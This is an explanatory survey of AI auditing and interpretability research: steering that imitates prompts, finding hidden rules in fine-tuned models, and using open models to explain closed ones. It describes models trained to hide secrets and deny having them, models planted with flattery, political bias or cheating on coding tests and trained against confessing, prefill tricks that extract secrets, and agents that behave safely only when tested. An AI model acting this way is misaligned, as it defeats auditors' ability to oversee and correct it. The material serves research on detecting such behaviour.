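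### Training steering to imitate a prompt

Finding a prompt that matches a steering vector is hard, but finding vectors that match a prompt is easier because a researcher can measure how the prompt changes the activations. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran the same answer through a model with and without an instruction in the prompt, such as one to be sycophantic. At each token and layer, the difference between the two activations is the vector that the instruction effectively added. Adding all these vectors to the run without the instruction would reproduce the prompted activations exactly.

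Most steering methods add the same vector at every token, but the instruction didn't act like this. In Llama-3.2-3B, it had a strong effect on some tokens and almost none on others. The effect was strongest at sentence boundaries and at points where a sycophantic answer might diverge from an ordinary one. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore trained a form of steering whose strength depends on the activation h at each token:

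h + s · max(0, w·h + c) · v

Here, s is the overall strength, v is the steering direction, and w and c determine how strongly to steer at that token. In the most faithful version, the steering acts at every layer, and training minimises the squared difference between the steered and prompted activations. For personality traits, training used only coherent answers in which the prompt had produced the right behaviour.

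They measured how closely each method imitated the prompt with the relative error

‖d(prompt) − d(steering)‖ / ‖d(prompt)‖

where d is the change that the prompt or the steering makes to an activation. An error of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 is no better than leaving the model unsteered. They also measured the error between differently worded instructions for the same trait. This is the comparison missing from Mishra and colleagues' experiments, because it shows how much the activations vary between prompts that ask for the same thing.

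For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, from layer 10 onwards, steering reproduced an instruction's effect with clearly lower error than equivalent instructions did. Part of this advantage may come from averaging. If each instruction has a shared effect plus an unrelated deviation of size δ, two instructions differ by √2 × δ, while steering that learned only the shared effect differs from each by δ, which is 29% less. Steering would still have captured what the instructions have in common, which matters more than the details of one wording.

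Steering at a single layer gave an error above 1 at that layer, meaning the activations were further from the prompted ones than they were without steering. In later layers the error fell below 1. The theory of basins would predict this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that basins are the cause.

The table gives average scores for three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) when each method's answers were as coherent as those from prompting. All the methods except difference in means were trained to match prompted activations.

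| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Variable strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Variable strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Steering with variable strength at all layers scored slightly higher than prompting on both Llama models and much higher on Qwen. Varying the strength helped considerably when steering at one layer but made little difference when steering at all layers. Constant steering at all layers also came fairly close to the prompted activations, probably because later layers redistributed its effect among the tokens.

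On AxBench's layer-20 concepts, the imitation outscored prompting on both Gemma-2 2B (0.871) and Gemma-2 9B (1.120). Its answers contained the concepts more often but were less relevant to the questions.

Steering did worse on instructions about format, such as giving an answer in a set number of sections. Four models followed 49% to 71% of these instructions when steered and 62% to 86% when prompted. For several types of instruction, training barely reduced the activation error, which suggests that one direction per layer can't represent what the prompt does. The test also put steering at a disadvantage, because the method can't specify details such as the number of sections.

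Another version was trained only to make the prompted answers more likely, ignoring the intermediate activations. It did better on format in all four models, scoring 69.0% rather than 48.8% on Phi-3-mini. For these instructions, the prompt's behaviour was easier to reproduce without trying to match its internal state.

### What can a researcher infer from equal behaviour?

If a prompt and a steering vector produce the same behaviour across the cases that matter, someone who only wants the behaviour can use either. The match also shows that users who can only write prompts can produce the behaviour. Successful steering alone doesn't show this, so Mishra and colleagues are right to recommend that safety tests report the effects of steering and prompting separately. For example, they cite an 8% rate of misaligned behaviour from one trial of Anthropic's steering against evaluation awareness.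 That figure doesn't estimate how often customers would see such behaviour.

The recommendation doesn't depend on the theorem. Even if a prompt could reproduce every steered activation exactly, nobody would know how likely users were to write it. And since different activations can lead to the same behaviour, users could still encounter that behaviour even if no prompt reproduces the steered activation exactly.

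Matching behaviour is weak evidence that a prompt and steering work by the same mechanism, as the copied answer shows. Differences in activations don't tell us much either, because paraphrasing a prompt also changes them. Similar activations still don't show how the model reached them. Heyman and Vandeputte found that constant and variable steering at all layers both came close to the prompted activations but used very different vectors. To find out how a prompt acts at one layer, they recommend replacing its effect at that layer alone and leaving the rest of the prompted run unchanged.

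A better test of mechanism is whether the model can use the steered state in further computation as it would use the prompted one. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) distinguishes controlling an answer from recreating an activation that the model naturally computes and uses in later computation. In the museum example, changing the date to Tuesday makes the model answer "Yes", and a steering vector might do the same with the date left as Monday. A researcher could then ask both versions what day tomorrow is, while continuing to steer the second. The prompted model should answer "Wednesday". If the steered model does too, the vector probably changed its representation of the date. If it answers "Tuesday", the vector probably acted on the rule about Mondays or on the answer itself. On a closed model, a researcher can run only the prompted half of this test.

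## Can hidden rules and goals be inferred from behaviour?

A model may follow a rule that it never mentions. For example, it might answer "No" to any question about a museum if the passage contains the word "Monday", even when the question is about Tuesday. An auditor looking for the rule can search the model's answers for a pattern, ask the model for its reasons, or inspect its internals. Researchers have compared these approaches by training rules, secrets and goals into models and checking which auditors discover them. Auditors without white-box tools usually did at least as well as those with them. The main exception was a test in which the auditor saw only ten answers and the model gave no reliable explanation.

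### When a better question would have been enough

A white-box tool can look useful only because nobody questioned the model well, a problem that *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls the elicitation confounder. For example, an auditor might find an active sparse autoencoder feature for days of the week and correctly guess the model's hidden Monday rule. If the model would have stated the rule when asked, the auditor didn't need the tool.

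They also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the questions and answers that the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new question and Y the model's answer to it. Let Acc be the highest accuracy that any method of predicting Y could reach with the information in brackets, together with X. Then

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the conditional mutual information, or how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. The lower limit is zero because a predictor can always ignore W. The upper limit holds because the gain in accuracy can't exceed the average amount by which W changes the probability of "Yes", and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits that change.

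With natural logarithms, an evenly balanced yes/no answer carries 0.69 units of information. A tool that supplies 0.02 units can raise the best possible accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, and one that only repeats the explanation can't raise it at all.

Real auditors don't reach the best possible accuracy, so a tool that adds no information may still help them by pointing to a pattern they missed in the answers. A fair comparison therefore has to give the auditor without the tool a good method as well as the same answers.

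### Ten answers and a hidden rule

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to follow randomly generated rules. Each copy gives a yes/no answer about whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film or whether a request violates a policy. Five of the ten input fields have two possible values, such as new or used, and the other five are numbers, such as the price. Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of these fields. A tree with two fields might split first on whether the car is new and then on whether it costs more than $50,000.

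A third of the models learned only the answers. Another third also learned to give the true reason after each answer, and the rest learned to give a false reason, taken from a second tree that shared no fields with the first. The rule never appeared in the prompt, so an auditor couldn't read it there.

For each model, the auditor saw ten random inputs with the model's answers and, in some versions, the output of one tool on the same inputs. GPT-5.1 used this information to write down the likely rule, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 other inputs. Zhong and colleagues obtained an explanation by prefilling "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting the model continue.

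The white-box tools included the plain gradient and relevance patching (RelP), the rule described in the section on gradients. The logit lens, like the tuned lens, reads a provisional next-token prediction from each layer. Circuit tracing follows the influence of one internal feature on another. The table gives average accuracy, with a margin of error of about two points at 90% confidence.

| What the auditor had besides the ten answers | No explanations in training | True explanations | False explanations |
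|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Prefilled explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Nothing, but a vote among decision trees replaces GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

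True explanations were more useful than any white-box tool, and the test may understate their value. The model's continuation stopped after ten tokens, which is probably too short for a reason with three or four conditions. Each reason also covers only the branch of the tree that applied to that input, so ten reasons can't cover all 16 branches of a tree with four fields.

False explanations lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points, probably because the auditor also saw the answers. Each answer comes from one tree and its false reason from another, so a model may output "yes, because the car is new" for one new car and "no, because the car is new" for another. An auditor who looked for such contradictions would have grounds to ignore the explanations.

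Where the model gave no reliable explanation, relevance patching raised accuracy by 3.7 to 4.7 points. The voting results in the last row of the table suggest that some of this gain didn't depend on the model's internals. The voting method generates many decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten answers and lets them vote on each new input. With false explanations, it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching and beat the plain gradient. The comparison favours voting because the method assumes that the rule is a decision tree, which a real auditor wouldn't know. But it shows that GPT-5.1 didn't extract all the information in the answers.

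Relevance patching was better at identifying which fields mattered than at recovering the whole rule. Zhong and colleagues measured field identification with F1, which falls when the auditor names a wrong field or misses a right one. For models without explanations, relevance patching raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. With four fields, F1 rose from 34.0% to 56.7%, but accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%. A tree of this size contains 15 questions, and ten answers are too few to establish all their thresholds.

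When explanations were absent or false, relevance patching led by about 10 points if the auditor saw three answers, but the lead narrowed as the number of answers rose to 50.

### Why most of the tools failed

Every tool scores each field, and a useful score should be high when the rule uses that field. Zhong and colleagues tested this on the two-valued fields in 80 of the car models. They calculated how much of the variation in the scores depended on which field was being scored, how much more on the field's value, and how much more on whether the rule used the field.

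| Method | Which field it was | The field's value | Whether the rule used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, favouring rare features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A logit lens might give "colour" a high score in every model, whether or not colour affects the decision. The score would then show only that the input mentions colour, which the auditor can already see. A gradient measures how sensitive the answer is to the input, so it is usually larger for the fields that the rule uses.

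The sparse autoencoder result is harder to interpret. The plain gradient contained information about the rule, but almost none of it remained once the researchers expressed the gradient as autoencoder features. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the features do not divide up the gradient well. The autoencoders also came from a public collection for the original Gemma 2, so they might lack features for the newly learned rule. And the scores counted only features whose written descriptions mentioned the field, so poor descriptions could have hidden a useful signal.

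Zhong and colleagues then had Claude Code, a programming agent, search for a better method. It tried 78 variants in about 25 hours, including ones that used hidden states, attention weights and autoencoder features. The best variant still depended on relevance patching and improved on it by only one or two points.

### Models trained to keep secrets

In Pando the auditor has to reconstruct a rule, but sometimes the hidden information is a single fact. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they had one:

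- The first gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- The second follows an instruction encoded in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, without revealing what the instruction is.
- The third answers personal questions as if the user were female, or in another version male, but denies knowing the user's gender.

A smaller model acted as auditor and tried to guess the secret from one exchange and the output of one technique. When the exchange was an ordinary conversation, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders improved its guesses in most settings. The same tools gave little or no help when applied to the original models, which had not been trained on the secret, so the improvement came from the secret and not from the auditor's prior assumptions.

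Prefilling worked much better when the auditor asked for the secret directly. Starting the model's answer with "My secret is:" revealed the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Having the model write the user's next message did too, perhaps because it had learned secrecy only for its own side of a conversation. The white-box tools still helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the activations may contain no trace of it. Nearly all the methods did poorly on the hidden word, because training had strongly suppressed that English token. Asking for the word in another language helped.

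These secrets may have been unusually easy to find. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a longer conversation might reveal them without any special technique, and a good guesser can work out "gold" from the hints.

### Auditing 56 models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives the auditor a less specific task. The team trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or cheating on impossible programming problems. They made four models for each behaviour, two trained on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. One model in each pair received stronger training against confessing.

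The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat freely with the model and use one additional tool, and then it made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each tool 16 times on every model.

| Addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
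| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

A second language model generated many varied prompts and returned all the results to the agent. Without this help, the agent used the techniques poorly. It never tried raw text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it, and it often prefilled words that the model would probably have written anyway. The gain of up to 23.5 points therefore came from better prompts rather than more access. Sheshadri and colleagues would have missed this if they had compared white-box tools only with ordinary chat.

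White-box tools helped most with models that had learned from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing. On these models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with one of the five white-box tools. Raw text continuation with generated prompts reached 86.6%, probably because it resembles the documents the models were trained on. With stronger training against confessing, the white-box tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone. For models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

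The tools' effectiveness also varied by behaviour. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, and the agent identified this in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat, eight with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and 15 with prefilling using generated prompts. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. No white-box tool helped find this behaviour, but when the model wrote the user's side of the conversation, it invented users from Anthropic, and the agent then worked out the behaviour.

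The agent did not always guess correctly, even when it had useful evidence. On the model that cheated at programming, sparse autoencoders showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. A more capable agent might do better with the same evidence.

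The comparison was also uneven, which may have held back the white-box tools. The autoencoders, the logit lens and the activation oracles read activations from 50 fixed, generic prompts, whereas the agent could give the prompt generator hints about what to investigate. If none of the 50 prompts mentions Anthropic, the activations may not reflect a behaviour that only Anthropic's staff would see. Reading activations from the generator's prompts would be a fairer test.

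In these studies, "black-box" also covers techniques that many customers can't use. Getting a model to continue raw text or write the user's message requires control over the markers that structure a conversation, which an ordinary chat interface doesn't provide.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for strange behaviour in models' answers to real users' prompts. An investigating model flags something unexpected, edits the prompt in five to 15 ways, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. In one case Gemma-3-27B misread a short program that chooses random numbers, apparently because of the names of the program's inputs. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers when the inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 after the investigator renamed them "a" and "b". A complete investigation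 costs about $1 to $2.

Karvonen and colleagues then used these experiments to test white-box tools. Claude Opus 4.8 saw the original conversation and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour substantially, and had to judge whether the claim was true. The claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. In some versions, Opus could also make up to five calls to a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder (a model trained to describe activations in words).

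None of the tools improved the predictions for either model tested. This was true whether GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and a night of automated attempts to improve the tools' settings and instructions didn't change it. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly described a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

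Tools that read activations added nothing reliable in Pando either. The tools that helped there used gradients, which Karvonen and colleagues did not test. Gradients would be worth testing next because they measure an effect on the output, although renaming a variable may be too large a change for a gradient to predict well.

Editing the prompt is still the better method for an auditor who can query the model, because it gives the answer directly. Karvonen and colleagues recognise this and treat their test as practice for harder questions. For example, no simple edit can settle whether a model behaved well because it privately recognised that it was being evaluated. Their filters also kept only behaviours with a coherent cause that prompt edits could isolate, so the test provides weaker evidence about behaviours without such a cause.

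### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Planted behaviours can make white-box tools look better than they are. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning often leaves traces unrelated to the current prompt. If a model represents "gold" at the start of every answer, even when nobody has mentioned metals, an auditor can find the secret by looking for concepts unrelated to the prompt. Natural behaviours usually depend on something in the prompt, such as a variable called "max", so there is no unrelated concept to find.

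Cywiński and colleagues encountered the same problem. In an earlier draft, they trained two kinds of model without mixing in unrelated conversations, and white-box tools were unrealistically good at finding the hidden word. For the final version, they added ten unrelated examples for every example involving the secret.

However, the contrast between planted and natural behaviours is less sharp than Karvonen and colleagues suggest. They write that tools like theirs clearly helped in earlier audits of fine-tuned models, and cite AuditBench as an example. But in AuditBench, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model, despite occasional successes. The same tools also failed on Pando's rules, which are planted too. One likely reason is that every Pando input mentions all ten fields, so an unexpected concept can't reveal the rule, and the auditor has to find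 out which fields the model uses.

Planting a behaviour can also favour black-box methods. A model that has read thousands of documents about its own behaviour may reproduce them when asked to continue a text, and a model that learned a secret from a few hundred examples may reveal it in response to unusual prompts. Success rates on planted behaviours are therefore not a reliable estimate of how well either kind of method would detect a goal that emerged during ordinary training.

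White-box tools can work on natural behaviours when the researcher already knows what to look for. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, compared how six leading models respond to pressure in a prompt. When asked to reveal its reasoning, GPT-5 withheld it but still answered on 99 of 100 prompts, while the other five models never did this. The outputs don't show what causes the difference. Llama was the only model whose internals were available, and a probe predicted with 87% accuracy which of two kinds of response it would give before it began to write. Adding the probe's direction to the activations raised one behaviour from 0% to 86%, while removing the direction cut its natural rate by more than half. A random direction of the same size had no effect. This white-box analysis relied on black-box work, because Jalal-Kamali had first identified the behaviours by reading and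 classifying answers.

### Is a model's account of itself evidence?

A self-explanation is useful if it helps someone predict what the model will do next. In Pando, self-explanations helped only when training had made them true, and an auditor can't tell whether they are true from how confident they sound. The auditor can still test them. If a model says it rejected a car because of the price, the auditor can change the price and ask again.

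Karvonen and colleagues tried to make such explanations more reliable by training models on experimental results. After each answer, the model had to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would have changed its behaviour. Two Qwen models became much better at this, including on prompts from a different source, and came close to the performance of Claude Opus 4.8 predicting from the same conversation.

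The trained models might have improved by examining their own internal states, or only by learning general patterns in their behaviour. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict both their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other about as well as the other predicted itself, so there was no evidence that a model has privileged access to the causes of its behaviour. As with follow-up questions that predict whether an answer is right, a model's prediction can be correct without reporting an internal state.

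Training models to write full explanations was less successful. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because they included specific, confident claims that were often false.

Explanations from white-box tools need the same scrutiny. Karvonen and colleagues reviewed four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly. In all four, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. These suggestions may have been right, but an auditor could have reached them by asking a capable model.

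### When the auditor can run experiments

Pando limits the auditor to ten answers. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, removed nearly all such limits. They trained small networks on simulated patients to predict deaths after a type of brain haemorrhage, and planted a relationship in some of the networks. In one, the risk rose only when two laboratory values were both high. GPT-6 Astra then had to describe what each network had learned.

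With the weights in its prompt and no tools, Astra found the relationship in all 12 attempts on networks of 353 weights. On networks of 3,457 weights, it succeeded in four of six attempts, and its descriptions of the same network varied widely. It couldn't do the necessary arithmetic, so it described the network's behaviour around one typical patient and applied that description to all patients.

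Liu and Yang then gave Astra a tool for running calculations. In one version the tool contained the weights, and in the other it returned only the network's predictions. Astra found the planted relationship in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and its descriptions were as accurate without the weights as with them.

The results were similar when Astra had to find a group of patients for whom the predictions were wrong. Liu and Yang had trained one network on records that omitted many deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra identified this group almost exactly in all six runs, three with the network's weights and three without. An ordinary program that used only the predictions also found the group, in under a second, but put the age limit at 70. The people who wrote the program knew what kind of group to search for, while Astra designed its own search.

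The likely reason is that these networks are easy to explore. They have at most 20 inputs, their outputs change smoothly with their inputs, and they can make thousands of predictions in seconds. The tasks also concern what the network predicts, not how, so querying it directly measures what is being tested. Liu and Yang cite another study in which an auditor with few queries and no calculator did worse than one that could read the weights, which suggests the number of queries matters. A language model accepts far more varied inputs, so no auditor could cover them as thoroughly.

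Correcting the network required its weights, and Astra was worst at this task. When it had to find the problem as well as fix it, it chose the wrong group every time. When it was told the group and had the calculator, it removed most of the error but changed other patients' predictions more than the instructions allowed.

### Models that agree on every test

An auditor can't try every prompt. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the resulting limit as a theorem. Suppose an evaluation covers a finite set of interactions, and two possible models behave identically in all of them but differently elsewhere. Each possible result of the evaluation is then equally likely under either model, so no analysis of the results can tell the models apart.

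The proof is short because the assumptions nearly contain the conclusion. They state that such a pair of models exists, and a test on which both models behave identically cannot distinguish them. The theorem also assumes that models can react to signs of being tested, but the conclusion would hold without that assumption. Signs of testing make such pairs more likely because they let a model behave well in evaluations in general, not only on particular prompts.

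Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with agents that cross a grid containing lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, visible guardrails line a bridge. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes the safe path if more than 90% of the guardrails are present and a risky shortcut otherwise. Both pass every test, but in real use the guardrails are missing half the time, and the second agent then takes the shortcut.

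A second result limits how far behaviour can change between testing and real use. If Z is what the model can observe and R is whether it is in a test, with tests and real use equally common, then

difference in behaviour ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R))

where the difference is the largest gap in the probability of any set of actions. If Z carries 0.005 units of information about R, the gap can be at most 10 percentage points. If tests look exactly like real use, the gap is zero. A finite test could still miss a rare failure, but the model would have no way to save its failures for customers.

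Looking inside the model, the usual suggestion, works only if the auditors' tool measures the part that differs. On the grid, an activation probe might show that the second agent represents how many guardrails there are, but the first agent might represent this too, since guardrails are a prominent part of the scene. A gradient could also fail, because the guardrails are complete in every test layout. A slight change would leave the second agent above its 90% threshold and have no effect on its path. The same saturation misleads gradient methods on images.

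Activation patching could distinguish the agents by inserting activations from a layout without guardrails, but a researcher who has thought of that layout can test both agents on it directly. Examining the internals is most useful earlier, if it shows that guardrails influence the choice of path before anyone has thought to remove them.

### The same answers by different methods

Two models can also give the same answer to every input but compute it differently, for example when adding days of the week. The days can be numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday and placed at equal distances around a circle. To find the day five days after Thursday, a network has to add 3 and 5 and subtract 7, which gives 1, or Tuesday.

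Let α and β be the angles of the two numbers on the circle. One network could multiply their coordinates, using

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

and the matching formula for the sine. The result is the point at angle α + β, which is the correct day. Another network could first add the two points as vectors. The sum (x, y) lies on the line halfway between them, and doubling its angle gives the same direction, α + β. The network can do this by calculating (x² − y², 2xy). If both networks choose the day closest to this direction, they agree on all 49 pairs of numbers.

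Log-probabilities might distinguish the networks. The first method always produces a vector of length 1. The second produces a vector of length 4 when the two numbers are equal, but only about 0.2 when they are three or four days apart, which could make the network less confident in those cases. If a later layer rescales every vector to length 1, the lengths no longer differ, and no question about days can distinguish the networks.

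Many white-box tools would also miss the difference. A probe that reads the correct day from the final vector would succeed on both networks. So would a probe trained to find the sum of the two points, because a probe with access to both points can add them itself, even if the network doesn't.

A researcher could distinguish the two networks by adding a small vector to the first point and subtracting it from the second. This can't change the output of the network that adds the points, because their sum stays the same, but it generally changes the output of the network that multiplies their coordinates. Most of the shifted points don't correspond to any day, so changing the words in the input can't reproduce this test.

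Comparing the weights directly would be less informative. Liu and Yang rearranged the internal units of two of their networks and reversed the signs of half of those units, with compensating changes elsewhere. This changed the weights but not the networks' predictions or how they computed them, and Astra's descriptions of the planted relationships stayed almost the same.

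## Can an open model explain a closed one?

Nobody outside OpenAI can patch activations in GPT-4o, but anyone with the hardware can patch them in Llama. Suppose a researcher finds that Llama answers the museum question using a few attention heads that copy the day of the week from "Today is Monday" to the end of the prompt. Concluding that GPT-4o does the same requires assuming that both models compute the answer in similar ways. The researcher can't check this directly without access to GPT-4o's activations, but they can check whether the two models give similar answers and whether the same deletions from the prompt change those answers.

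### Four kinds of agreement

Chlenski and colleagues, a team at Meta, ran these checks on eleven models: four from the Qwen 2.5 family, four Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They ran the four Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B themselves and reached the other six through APIs. They counted all six as closed, although three are Llama models with published weights.

Their main benchmark, BoolQ, has 3,270 passages, each with a true/false question. They deleted every sentence of every prompt one at a time, including the instructions and the question, for 27,516 deletions in total. They then compared pairs of models on four kinds of measurement. Each comparison uses r², the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one model's measurements that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. r² ignores differences in scale, which is useful because log-odds can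 exceed 30 in GPT-4.1 but stay below 10 in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Measure | What it compares | Access needed to the model being explained | Median r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Log-odds on each prompt | Log-probabilities | 0.718 |
| Attribution | Change in log-odds after each deletion | Log-probabilities | 0.451 |
| Internal response | Attention to each sentence | Attention weights | 0.904 |
| | Size of the change in the final vector | Activations | 0.843 |
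| | Direction of that change | Activations | 0.201 |
| Cross-level | Attention in the open model against attributions in the other | Log-probabilities | 0.002 |

The internal comparisons cover only the five models the team ran itself. For pairs of one open and one closed model, the medians were 0.669 for predictions and 0.404 for attributions. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, the median for attributions across all pairs fell to 0.168.

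Random variation in the closed models explains almost none of this disagreement, since repeated runs showed that it would still allow an r² of at least 0.913 for every pair. Some of the agreement has little to do with what the sentences say. For example, deleting the question moves most models away from their answers, whatever the question was. To measure this effect, the team took prompts where the models had given the same answers and shuffled one model's attributions among segments with the same role and position, which left an r² of 0.175. For passage sentences alone, the r² was 0.404 before shuffling and only 0.017 after, so agreement on these sentences is a cleaner measure of whether two models use the same evidence.

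### Why predictions seem to agree more

The higher correlation between models for predictions than for attributions depends on mixing prompts whose correct answers differ. Suppose two models give average log-odds of +5 when the answer is "true" and −5 when it is "false", and each model's log-odds vary independently around these averages with a standard deviation of 2. If half the answers are true, the correlation between the models is 25/(25 + 4), or 0.86, and r² is 0.74. Within either group, the correlation is zero. Mixing the groups doesn't raise the correlation for attributions in this way, because each attribution is a difference between two log-odds for the same question, so the +5 or −5 cancels out.

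The gap therefore shrinks when Chlenski and colleagues separate the two groups:

| Prompts | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

When both models are right, they agree more on the evidence than on how strongly to favour the answer. The paper's claim that models which agree on the answer often disagree on the reason is a fair warning, but the comparison of 0.718 with 0.451 exaggerates the disagreement. Agreement on predictions is still a good way to choose a surrogate, because it had a rank correlation of 0.94 with agreement on attributions across the 55 pairs of models.

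### Same size, different direction

A deletion changes the model's final vector z by some amount Δz. Since log-odds are a projection of z onto a fixed vector v, the attribution is

Δz·v = (length of Δz) × (length of v) × (cosine of the angle between them)

Suppose deleting "Today is Monday" moves the final vector by a length of 10 in two models, and v has length 1 in both. If the cosine is 0.3 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, the log-odds fall by 3.0 and 0.5. The deletion lowers the log-odds six times as much in the first model, even though the final vector moves the same distance in both.

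Much of the agreement on size comes from the structure of the prompt. Deleting an instruction such as "respond only with 'true' or 'false'" changes the final vector a lot in every model, but barely changes which answer the model favours. When Chlenski and colleagues shuffled the sizes among segments with the same role and position, r² fell from 0.843 to 0.681. For passage sentences alone, agreement on size was 0.599.

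For direction, the paper suggests, but did not test, that training pushes models towards the same likely answers and constrains the rest of the activation space less. Also, most of the cosines are near zero and the largest are about 0.4, which leaves little variation for two models to share. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because on passage sentences the open models' attributions had an r² of 0.394 and their cosines only 0.137. One likely reason is that a cosine ignores how far the vector moved, so a sentence with almost no effect counts as much as a decisive one.

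### Attention is stable but uninformative

Similar attention patterns don't show that two models share a mechanism. Even Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which answered very differently from the larger models, spread its attention across sentences much as they did. This shared pattern explained only 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions.

Attention weights can't be negative, so they can't distinguish a sentence that supports "true" from one that supports "false". In a fairer test, which used only the size of the other model's attributions, average attention explained 20% of the variation. Part of that comes from the question, which gets the most attention and has the largest effect. On passage sentences alone, the figure was 14%. The distance each deletion moved the surrogate's final vector explained 42.5%. An open model's internals can therefore help predict which passage sentences matter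 to another model, but averaged attention is the wrong measure to use.

The result doesn't cover every use of attention. Chlenski and colleagues averaged the attention heads, took their maximum or combined them across layers by a fixed rule. AT2 instead learns a separate weight for each head, and it predicted the effects of deletions well within a single model. Chlenski and colleagues' tests, like those of ContextCite, also favour deletion-based methods.

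### When Qwen explains GPT-4o

Benchmark averages hide large differences between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues looked for a way to tell, from the open model alone, when its explanation would also hold for the closed one. They measured how much each sentence in a passage supports the open model's answer by deleting the sentence and recording the fall in the answer's log-odds. A prompt ranks high if one sentence gives strong support.

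They ranked the prompts by support in Qwen 2.5 14B, then checked whether the same passage sentence most influenced Qwen and GPT-4o. In the top third of prompts, the two models matched 82% of the time. For these prompts, a randomly chosen sentence would have matched GPT-4o's 29% of the time, and the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched 63% of the time. In the other two thirds, Qwen matched GPT-4o only 47% of the time.

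The same pattern appeared with all six closed models: Qwen's agreement rate was 76% to 86% in the top third and 43% to 53% elsewhere. Llama 3.1 8B was nearly as good a surrogate. On Qwen's top third, a typical pair of closed models shared a top sentence only 78% of the time, so Qwen was about as good a guide to GPT-4o as another closed model.

Qwen's confidence in its answer could not replace support as a way to predict whether its top sentence would match a closed model's. Qwen's top sentence matched a typical closed model's on 57% of the third of prompts where Qwen was most confident, and on 61% of the rest. A model can be very confident in an answer without relying on any single sentence.

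The method works best on questions whose answers are stated in the passage. Qwen answered "true" to more than 80% of the questions in its top third, and the passage usually states a "true" answer in one sentence. A "false" answer often depends on what the passage leaves out, which deleting text cannot reveal. High support raised the matching rate much less among "false" answers.

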